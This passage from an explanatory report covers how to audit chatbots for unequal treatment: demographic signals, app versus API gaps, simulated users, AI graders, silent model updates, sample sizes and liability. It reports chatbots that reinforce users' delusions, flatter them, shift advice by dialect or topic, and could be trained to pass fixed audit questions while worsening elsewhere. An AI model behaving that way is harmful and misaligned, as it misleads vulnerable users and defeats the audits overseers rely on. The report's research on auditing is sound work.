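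The figure of "more than half of the questions" counts how often the researchers detected a difference, not how large it was. With 8,011 conversations, a tiny shift in the probability of a "yes" can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. The study compared answers with one another, not with the correct answer, so it cannot show which group received worse advice.

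### Four signals of the same identity

Researchers have used names, explicit labels, dialect and past conversations to tell a model who the user is, often assuming that these cues are interchangeable. Two papers first published in January 2026 tested that assumption. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared all four cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, legal and salary advice.

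The way a user's race was signalled affected a model's answers more than the race itself. The researchers measured how far each signal moved the answers from those the model gave with no signal. For Black and White users signalled in the same way, these shifts had a correlation of about 0.98, so they varied almost identically from question to question. For users of the same race signalled in different ways, the correlation was about 0.66.

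Conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals led to opposite, statistically significant findings about which race got the better outcome. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. Testing only one signal would have shown a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

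One reason is that models recognise some signals far better than others. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to state the user's race.

| Signal of a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B inferred a Black user | GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label in memory | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
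| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

GPT-5.2's inferences about users predicted its advice better than the researchers' signals did. Other things being equal, it recommended $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. Kearney and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction in other models.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. For each signal, they looked for differences by each of these three attributes in eight kinds of task, making 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt led to a significant difference in one comparison, a real past conversation in nine, and an explicit statement of the attribute in the user's own message in 20. Only five conversations represented each group, so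 some of the nine differences may be due to the particular conversations the researchers picked.

Different signals of a user's age can have opposite effects. Models recommended up to $5,000 more to older users who stated their age, perhaps because age suggested experience. But the models that Kearney and colleagues tested recommended less after real conversations with older people.

These results make OpenAI's test less reassuring, because a stored name is one of the weakest signals about a user. An assistant with memory may also hold explicit notes. If it infers from a chat about pensions that the user is 62 and saves that, the inference becomes an explicit label that the model will read before answering later questions about jobs or health. A test that varies only names would not reveal the effect of such notes.

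### Dialect, English proficiency and disability

Unlike a name or a label, dialect changes the wording of the question itself. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their test questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice. Depending on the type of advice, outcomes for dialect speakers ranged from 8 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher than for people who wrote standard English. A model can therefore treat dialect speakers differently without identifying their race, so preventing it from guessing race would not solve the problem. The study compared the dialect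 only with standard English, so the model may have been reacting to any non-standard grammar.

Earlier findings on dialect are mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and others in which models proposed harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English. They also cite a study of recommendations for universities and places to live that found no significant difference between dialects.

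English proficiency may be a more serious concern, because models can detect it in ordinary text. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, thousands of real conversations and asked it to guess seven characteristics of each user. For most characteristics, it did no better than always guessing the largest group. It did better on gender and English proficiency, and was most accurate on proficiency.

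Neplenbroek and colleagues cite experiments by Poole-Dayan and others in which models gave less factual answers after reading short biographies of people with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. Detecting poor English does not by itself lead to worse answers, but these results would be a difference in quality, which OpenAI did not find between users with different names. People who struggle with English may also find it harder to check a wrong answer elsewhere.

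Hari and others found that models were more likely to associate a neutral question with a particular race or gender when the user mentioned a disability. This is indirect evidence of unequal treatment, because it concerns what models assume about disabled users and does not establish that those users get worse help.

### What people talked about before

If models can hardly tell who wrote a conversation, something else in it must be changing their advice. In June 2026, Neplenbroek and colleagues reported that the conversation's topic was the strongest predictor of these changes. They asked three open models questions from Kearney and colleagues' study after the same 8,011 conversations and after another 26,521 from India and the United States.

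The gaps between groups were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other four areas, the average gap was between 0.75 and 2.52 percentage points. But between two individual conversations, recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000, and answers in the other areas by up to 50 percentage points.

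Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job hunting. This situation is plausible, since someone who has spent an hour with a chatbot on job applications may well go on to ask what salary to request. Other links are harder to explain. People who had talked about pets were told more often to see a doctor, and a conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

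The researchers also compared pairs of users directly. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two people.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic got recommendations about $1,500 apart. Discussing different topics added about $180 to that difference, and belonging to different groups added between $3 and $14, so most of the variation in this comparison has some other source. The 22 topic categories were broad, so one person filed under travel might have discussed a hostel and another a five-star resort. In the larger collection, where most people started from one of 560 set questions, topics and other features together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations.

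Gaps between groups can arise because people choose different topics. Younger users talked more about looking for work. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which led chatbots to give more liberal answers to political questions. But topic explains only part of the gaps. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added it to their statistical models, the influence of demographic characteristics typically fell by about 14 per cent.

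Which group is disadvantaged may also depend on the chatbot. In this study, younger people got slightly lower salary recommendations, but Kearney and colleagues, who used many of the same conversations with other models, found that older people did.

### Whether a few hundred dollars matter

The average gap of $360 is less than half of one per cent of an $80,000 salary, and an employer might round it away in a negotiation. Among a million people it would add up to $360 million a year, but only if all of them asked for the recommended salary and got it. The average includes only significant gaps, measured between the two groups furthest apart in each case, so the usual gap between two groups is smaller.

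If other models' recommendations vary between individuals as much as Gemma's, the $360 gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the recommendations also follow a bell curve, a random member of the favoured group would get a higher recommendation than a random member of the other group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

Small gaps matter more when a single answer can decide what someone does. Among the yes-or-no questions, advice on benefits had the largest average gap, at 2.52 percentage points. If a million people in the less favoured group asked whether they qualified, about 25,000 more of them would be told "no" than if they had belonged to the other group. Some of these people would be entitled to the money and might never apply. Others would not be entitled, and a "yes" would have wrongly encouraged them. The studies do not show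 how many there are of each.

Real products could produce larger or smaller gaps than these experiments. The experiments paired one conversation with an unrelated question and required a one-word answer, while an assistant may have years of notes about a user and can explain its reasoning or ask for more information. Explicit notes about age or ethnicity could widen the gaps, but a fuller answer might narrow them, for instance by giving a salary range and advising the user to check what local employers pay.

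For any one person, the differences between individual conversations are a greater risk than the average gap between groups. The $20,000 figure is an extreme, but even Gemma's average difference of roughly $1,500 to $1,700 is more than four times that gap. A company that checked only group averages could report that groups were treated almost equally even though many users got arbitrary advice.

### When a topic stands in for a group

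Lenders can disadvantage an ethnic minority without recording anyone's ethnicity if they refuse loans in the postcodes where its members live. The postcode is then a proxy for ethnicity. The topic of a conversation could similarly be a proxy for age, if young people talk about job hunting more than others do and a chatbot recommends lower salaries after such talk.

The case against calling this discrimination is that the chatbot treats everyone who has been job hunting alike. A 60-year-old who has spent the morning on applications would get the same low salary figure as a 25-year-old. The model usually has not inferred the user's age, and nobody designed it to favour anyone. But a young person who asks for too little loses the same money whatever the cause, and the law in many countries recognises indirect discrimination of this kind.

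Whether the use of a proxy can be defended depends largely on its relevance to the decision. A lender can at least argue that postcodes help predict who will repay. A similar defence is hard to make for the chatbot, because the salary questions already stated the job and the applicant's qualifications, and owning a dog is not a reason to see a doctor about a symptom. These shifts in advice are faults even when they affect every group equally. If they regularly disadvantage one group, the result can reasonably be called discriminatory, but that is a different claim from saying that the model disfavours people because of who they are.

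Removing names and demographic notes from memory would remove the explicit signals, which have the strongest effects, but not the influence of topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user, but this worked only for political questions. A company would instead have to train its model to ignore information irrelevant to the question while still using relevant details, such as an allergy mentioned the week before. Until then, someone who wants to know what salary to ask for can use a new chat with memory switched off and include only the facts an employer would consider.

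## How auditing a chatbot differs from auditing a scoring model

An audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. For a scoring model, much of the test can come down to one division. Suppose an employer uses a model to sift job applications, and it passes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women on to an interview. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is:

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

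Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American employment regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because with only ten applicants of each sex the same gap would be four people against six and could easily be chance. But it gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the model selects for something the job requires.

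The auditor can make this calculation because every applicant filled in the same form, each got one of two outcomes, the same model scored them all, and the employer recorded the results. A chatbot has neither a standard form nor a fixed set of outcomes, and the model may change from one week to the next. The company stores conversations, but outsiders can't see them, and the company often doesn't know the user's sex or ethnicity.

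The four-fifths rule would also miss rare harms. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to 0.2 per cent of women and 0.1 per cent of men, the rates of safe answers would be 99.8 and 99.9 per cent. Their ratio is 0.999, which easily passes the rule, even though women would be twice as likely to get the dangerous advice.

### Set questions, real accounts and sock puppets

The cheapest substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers usually put the questions to a model through its API, the programming connection that developers use, rather than the public chat window. A program can ask thousands of questions overnight and repeat each one, so the auditor again has a fixed input and an outcome to count. But the model answers without memory of a user, and without the system prompt and filters that the company adds to its product.

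In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 set questions and copied the answers back. The researchers also sent the same questions repeatedly through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

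Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. When asked about companies, the chatbot included Tesla in 93 per cent of API answers and Patagonia in 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in users' accounts. On all nine questions, answers varied more between users than between API runs. An auditor relying on the API would have concluded that the chatbot recommended the same two companies to nearly everyone, which was not true for these users.

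A person's tastes ought to affect which films a chatbot suggests, so more variety is not a harm in itself. The audit also cannot show that memory caused the variety, because the app differs from the API in other ways. On two of the remaining questions, which came from a medical exam, users received a wider spread of answers, including some that never appeared through the API. That is more worrying, but the researchers had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

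Testing a personalised chatbot through real people's accounts is the most realistic method, but among the slowest. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used only 13 questions because participants dropped out of longer surveys. An auditor also can't rerun a real person's account as if its owner were ten years older. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes the same trade-off in audits of recommendation systems. This trade-off is the main reason for using sock puppets, whose details an auditor can change one at a time. OpenAI's test of swapped names works on this principle.

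Sock puppets are useful only if they get roughly the same replies as real users, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo checked this for three kinds. One placed a randomly chosen past conversation before the question, one searched for past conversation relevant to the question, and one gave the model a short description of the user. The two that used conversations produced less varied replies than real accounts did, while the descriptions tended to produce more varied ones. None of the three could replace real users as built, although the researchers think the descriptions could be adjusted to match them.

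The researchers then gave 514 exam questions to ten sock puppets of each kind. On 23 per cent of the questions, at least one GPT-4o mini puppet with a past conversation gave an answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs. A second batch of ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers, so the past conversations account for only part of that figure.

### The app and the API with memory switched off

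In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University, again including Ho and Koyejo, later tested whether the app and the API differ even without personalisation. They compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the others covered social bias, sycophancy and the reliability of factual answers. Between March and May 2026, they asked every question five times through the app and five times through the API.

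To make the comparison fair, the researchers used new accounts with memory and chat history switched off, opened a fresh window for each question and disabled web search where they could. Their software prepared each question on every system, then submitted it to all of them within seconds so that an update could not affect only one route.

On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. They were also slightly more consistent through the API, giving two answers of the same quality to a repeated question 96.9 per cent of the time, against 94.8 per cent in the app. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the accuracy gap between the API and the app was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between it and GPT-5.3 through the API.

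Some gaps were much larger than the average. On the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. On a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points worse in the app. Rankings also changed. On social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but worse in the app (90.8 against 93.9 per cent). Someone who relied on the API scores to choose the less biased model for a school to use in the app would have picked the wrong one.

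Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested whether an auditor could correct for the gap by giving the API the same system prompts as the app, using copies that had circulated publicly. The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the app, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap, and they cover only five of the systems.) Changing how randomly the models chose their words had no significant effect on accuracy.

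The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The team also could not confirm that models with the same name in both places were the same version, so version differences may explain some of the gap. This matters little to users, because the published score still does not describe the product they are using.

### Reading real conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to name five companies. Researchers can learn what people do ask by collecting chat histories that users have obtained under the GDPR and donated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses the histories of 300 users, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Donated logs can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion for weeks.

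A chat log does not include everything the model read before it replied, or the reply another person would have received. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), researchers started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's own life. The transcripts did not record how users or the platforms had set up each character, so if a character on Character.AI encouraged someone to drink, the researchers could not tell whether the company's model tended to do this or a user had written a character who drinks.

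Donors may also differ from other users. Compared with users who declined, the 237 Character.AI users who donated their logs in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) were more often single, had used chatbots for longer, confided more in them and tended to have lower well-being. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between donors and non-donors, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But both groups came from an already selected pool of established users, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who would never join such a study. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users are over-represented in WildChat, a large public collection whose contributors got free access to a chatbot in return for publishing their chats.

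Companies have the complete logs and can analyse them without staff reading individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the four steps of Anthropic's system for this, originally called Clio. A small model notes what each user asked for and leaves out personal details. The software groups similar requests and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a short summary of each remaining group, and another model checks the summaries for private information. Anthropic has also had models rate conversations directly, as in its study of 1.5 million chats with Claude.

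Using software to group similar conversations is the best hope for measuring rare harms, because it can cover so many conversations, but the grouping can also hide those harms. Suppose 20 conversations in a million contain the same dangerous advice about fasting. If the software puts them together, the group is too small to appear in the results. If it spreads them among larger groups on diet, sport and religion, the summaries will probably not mention them. A company can avoid this by searching for a particular failure, but only if someone already suspects it. Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of what to look for and what to publish.

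### Fifty-six conversations of twenty turns

Some failures appear only after many messages, so auditors also have one model play the user through a long conversation. They mostly do this through the API because it is easy to automate. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots.

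Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran such conversations in the ChatGPT app as well. They sent 14 opening messages to both GPT-4o and GPT-5 by both routes, for a total of 56 conversations. The messages were about conspiracy theories, possible signs of mania and home-made science. In one, the user says that elevators keep stopping on the floor the user is thinking of. Kimi K2, an open model, then played the user for 20 turns. It was told to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the half of the conversations that took place in the app.

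Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. Each instance scored 1 to 3 points depending on its strength, and one reply could contain several instances.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour, points per reply | Protective behaviour, points per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
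| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, whereas GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. With only 14 conversations in each row, GPT-5's differences could be chance, but the gap in GPT-4o's harmful behaviour is too large for that to be likely. The Stanford team found that API results usually made the product look better than it was. For GPT-4o in these conversations they made it look worse, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results.

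The averages also hide differences in timing. In the app, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth reply and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on and the user became more absorbed. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look like the more careful model.

Copying messages by hand is slow, which explains the small sample. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary mode so that one conversation would not affect the next, but this meant they could not test whether memory makes such spirals worse, as they suspect. The simulated user also behaved unrealistically. In one conversation, it kept typing to GPT-5 as it reported that it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, and then that it had reached the hospital.

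### Models that change without notice

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier run of the same 14 openings from mid-August. As marked by an AI grader, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August. In October the balance was reversed by a similar margin, although the model's name in the API was the same. The research assistants' marks for October give a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1 in favour of protective behaviour. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test procedure is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5's.

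The name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it was likely to change. The change may have been part of the work on distressed users that OpenAI described later that October. If so, the model improved, but the August audit was still out of date within two months, and auditors could not tell this from the name.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. They scored the disclosures of nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one the safety report describes. Seven of the nine also run a public chatbot, and none of these disclosed which dated version of the model it used. DeepSeek did at least document that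 the name deepseek-chat covered ten successive releases over 19 months.

One researcher assigned the scores using public documents, and a second checked them. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score does not mean that a company changes its models often. Replicate, a company that hosts other firms' models, has a technical solution to the problem. It labels each model version with a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version has not changed.

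Outsiders can also watch for changes. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and some APIs reveal these numbers. A shift in them suggests that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a program that requested a single word from 189 API connections every hour for more than four months. It detected 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Thirty-four of these affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might have expected to stay fixed. The method doesn't show whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous, and it doesn't work in a chat window, where users see no probabilities.

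### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 1,000, and the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen at least once. If the conversations are independent, the calculation is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This probability reaches 95 per cent when n is 2,995, or about 3,000 conversations. As a shortcut, auditors can divide three by the failure rate to estimate how many conversations they need. Kirgis and colleagues audited 56 conversations, which would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a failure. The researchers could still measure delusion reinforcement because it was common.

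An auditor who finds one failure still does not know how common failures are. One failure in 3,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. If the auditor finds none, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Comparing groups takes far more conversations. An auditor would need about 23,500 with each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that women get a bad reply in 2 conversations per 1,000 and men in 1.

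Auditors can't make up for a narrow set of conversations by repeating them. An auditor who ran 14 openings 215 times each would have 3,010 results, but would learn a lot about those 14 situations and very little about others. Conversations within one account also provide less information than separate ones, because they share a memory and are likely to go wrong together. Suppose 300 accounts hold ten conversations each, and the results within an account have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the total by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 3,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

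Time also limits chatbot audits. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies' systems. At that rate, 3,000 conversations of 20 turns would take 50 days, about as long as GPT-5's behaviour took to reverse.

An auditor who knows which users the chatbot is likely to fail needs far fewer conversations. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could arise because one user in 100 is in a mental-health crisis and the chatbot fails one in ten of these people. Twenty-nine independent conversations with such users would then give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For ethical reasons, a language model has to play the users in these conversations.

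### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users are mostly easier to deal with than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in about 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks, such as planning a trip or writing a job application. Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The models also praised the chatbot more and gave more personal details. A model trained on real users' messages came closer but wrote too little.

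Testing with simulated users can make a chatbot look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an AI agent that handled customer-service requests succeeded with 63.6 per cent of real people but with up to 77.8 per cent of simulated ones, which volunteered all the information it needed and seldom expressed anger. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users predicted results least accurately for speakers of African American English and Indian English. An audit for unequal treatment that relies on simulated users may therefore be least accurate for the people it is meant to protect.

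Tests of sycophancy depend on how users react when a chatbot disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines nearly 1,800 real conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Huang had models write the user's next message and compared it with what the user actually wrote.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
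|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

GPT-6 Luna pushed back just as often when the chatbot had agreed with it. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. One real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot endorsed the argument. The user then repeated it, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

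A simulator like this could spoil a test of flattery or delusion. If the simulated user objects mostly when the chatbot has made a mistake, a chatbot that gives way is often correcting itself rather than flattering the user. A simulated user with a delusion might also talk itself out of it. Luna did sometimes insist on its point by claiming the chatbot had misunderstood, and counting some of those messages as pushback narrows the gap with real users. Opus came closer to the human pattern but argued far too much. Huang used AI to label the messages, and the table omits real users who gave up after a challenge. An auditor has to check how realistic each simulator is by comparing it with real conversations.

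### Can AI mark the replies?

Chatbot audits can involve tens of thousands of conversations, too many for people to read, so auditors also use models to mark them. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had ten models hold 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. An AI grader checked the conversations for 809 helpful or harmful behaviours. By its marks, the models avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 per cent of tests. Experts reviewed a sample, and the grader agreed with the majority of them in 83.3 per cent of cases.

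Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If a coin toss would match the experts half the time, the share of the remaining distance that the grader covers is:

(83.3 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.67

Statisticians call this figure kappa, and 0.67 is usually considered fairly good. It is high enough to compare models on common behaviours but not to count rare ones. Although ImpactBench is large, it averages only six conversations per model for each behaviour.

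Human graders also disagree with each other. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the two research assistants' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other, and each assistant's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the AI grader's. The assistants agreed fairly well on whether a reply suggested outside help (kappa 0.73) but hardly at all on whether it contained harmful advice (0.13). A reply could plausibly count as either "harmful advice" or "delusion reinforcement", so a clearer definition would probably help more than a better grader. The broad ranking of the four models and routes stayed the same whoever graded the replies.

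When a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, false alarms are manageable. In a sample of 3,000, a grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good conversations would flag about 30, plus the three real failures if it catches them, and a person can read 33 conversations in a day or two. Missed failures are harder to find among the other 2,967. If people read a random 300 of those and find no failures, as many as 1 per cent of the 2,967, or around 30, could still be failures the grader missed.

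### Researcher access and users' privacy

Better access to real conversations would solve several of these problems. Auditors could base simulated users on real ones, find rare failures without waiting for them to occur, and check whether memory made a reply worse. But most users never agreed to let researchers read their conversations.

Removing names from chat logs is not enough to protect users' privacy. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which users directly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked an open model to infer such facts from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

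Some of this is unsurprising, since someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian than Pakistani. The errors also followed stereotypes. The model misidentified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical subjects with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Guessing someone's country also doesn't reveal their name. But a researcher or an advertiser with "anonymous" logs could still learn a lot that users had not meant to share. Deleting more from the logs would protect users better, but it would also remove the details an auditor needs to find out whether a chatbot treats women or older people worse.

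Companies can instead let researchers analyse the logs without seeing them. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers use its log-analysis system to study how people use Claude. Anthropic reported that outside testers it had asked to attack the system's privacy protections could not identify any users. However, Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy with invented medical chats and showed that protections of this kind can fail. They argue that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough.

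Contracts restrict outsiders who audit a chatbot without the company's help. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that could discourage independent testing. Cohere bans benchmarking, while the other five forbid using the service to develop competing products, which a company could interpret as covering an audit. Many companies' terms also restrict automated use of the chat window, so researchers who use the Stanford method take a legal risk. Companies have legitimate reasons for such rules, including protection against rivals and spam. Abraham and Bucknall propose exempting good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers publish their methods and notify the company.

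### What a workable audit would combine

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot with memory urges people in a mental-health crisis to contact someone who can help. Before seeing any results, the auditor would define an acceptable reply and set the highest tolerable failure rate. The company would then search its logs, which it need not hand over, to find out how often such conversations occur, how long they last and how people in them write. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that companies give researchers anonymised profiles, or artificial ones with the same statistical pattern, and explain how personalisation works.

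With this information, the auditor could build sock puppets and check that they react to disagreement much as real users do. Each would hold the same long conversation in the app twice, once with memory and once without. The auditor could still use the API to try thousands of openings cheaply and choose the most revealing ones for the app. Volunteers who are not in crisis could ask the chatbot a set of harmless, pre-written questions from their own accounts, to show whether the sock puppets' memories have effects of a realistic size. Logs donated by people who have been harmed could supply situations that neither the company nor the auditor had imagined.

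The auditor would also need to look at the memory itself. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated users carry out ordinary tasks with five experimental memory systems. Each user had 31 hidden facts about their skills, past and preferences. Nearly all the tasks succeeded, even when the assistant had no memory. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what the systems had stored, the average score was about 0.6 out of 1. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a helpful reply about what an assistant has recorded about someone, or whether the record is correct.

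An AI grader could mark the conversations first, and people could then read every one it flags and a random sample of the rest. The audit report would give the failure rate with its margin of error, the date, and the exact model version, which the company would have to disclose.

The company would repeat a shorter version of the test whenever the product changed enough to matter. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full new evaluation after a marked change in what the model can do or refuses to do, and updated documentation after a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of questions. The company would also have to disclose a change to the system prompt, the filters or another component within a set time. They leave the exact thresholds open. A company could train its model to do well on the fixed questions while its other answers got worse, so the auditor would have to keep some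 of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

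## Who answers for the harm

When a system harms someone, the law needs a person or institution to hold responsible. With a scoring model, it is usually clear who that is. If a bank refuses a loan because of a credit score, the bank has made the decision, and in the United States it must give the applicant its main reasons or explain how to get them. In the European Union, people can generally contest an important decision that software made alone and ask a human to review it.

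Discrimination law also protects groups. In the United States, if far fewer women than men pass an employer's test, the rejected women can challenge it, and the employer must then show that the test is relevant to the job. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

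These protections have gaps. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the difference in selection rates but sets no limit on it. It also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer can avoid the law by concluding that its managers make the decisions themselves. Sarah Wysocki, the Washington teacher, lost her job despite excellent reviews, but she could at least identify a decision, an institution and a score.

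### Where the chain breaks

If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify for housing benefit, they may not apply. No agency has then turned them down, so none has to give them reasons.

| | Credit or hiring score | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final choice | The bank or employer | The user, after reading the reply |
| What the person finds out | The refusal, often with reasons | Often nothing, since a bad reply looks like ordinary help |
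| Where the evidence is | In the institution's records, in a standard form | In a private conversation |
| How to contest the result | An appeal or a discrimination claim | A complaint to the company, or a lawsuit after the damage |
| Who can look for patterns | Auditors and regulators, by comparing outcomes | Mainly the company |

Responsibility is easier to assign when an institution uses a chatbot to deal with its own customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had a contract with the airline, a saved copy of the answer and a loss he could state in dollars.

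People who confide in ChatGPT or Character.AI rarely have all three. The user also takes the last step, such as sending a message, stopping a medicine or harming themselves, so the company can argue that the user's own choice or an earlier illness caused the damage.

### Garcia and Raine

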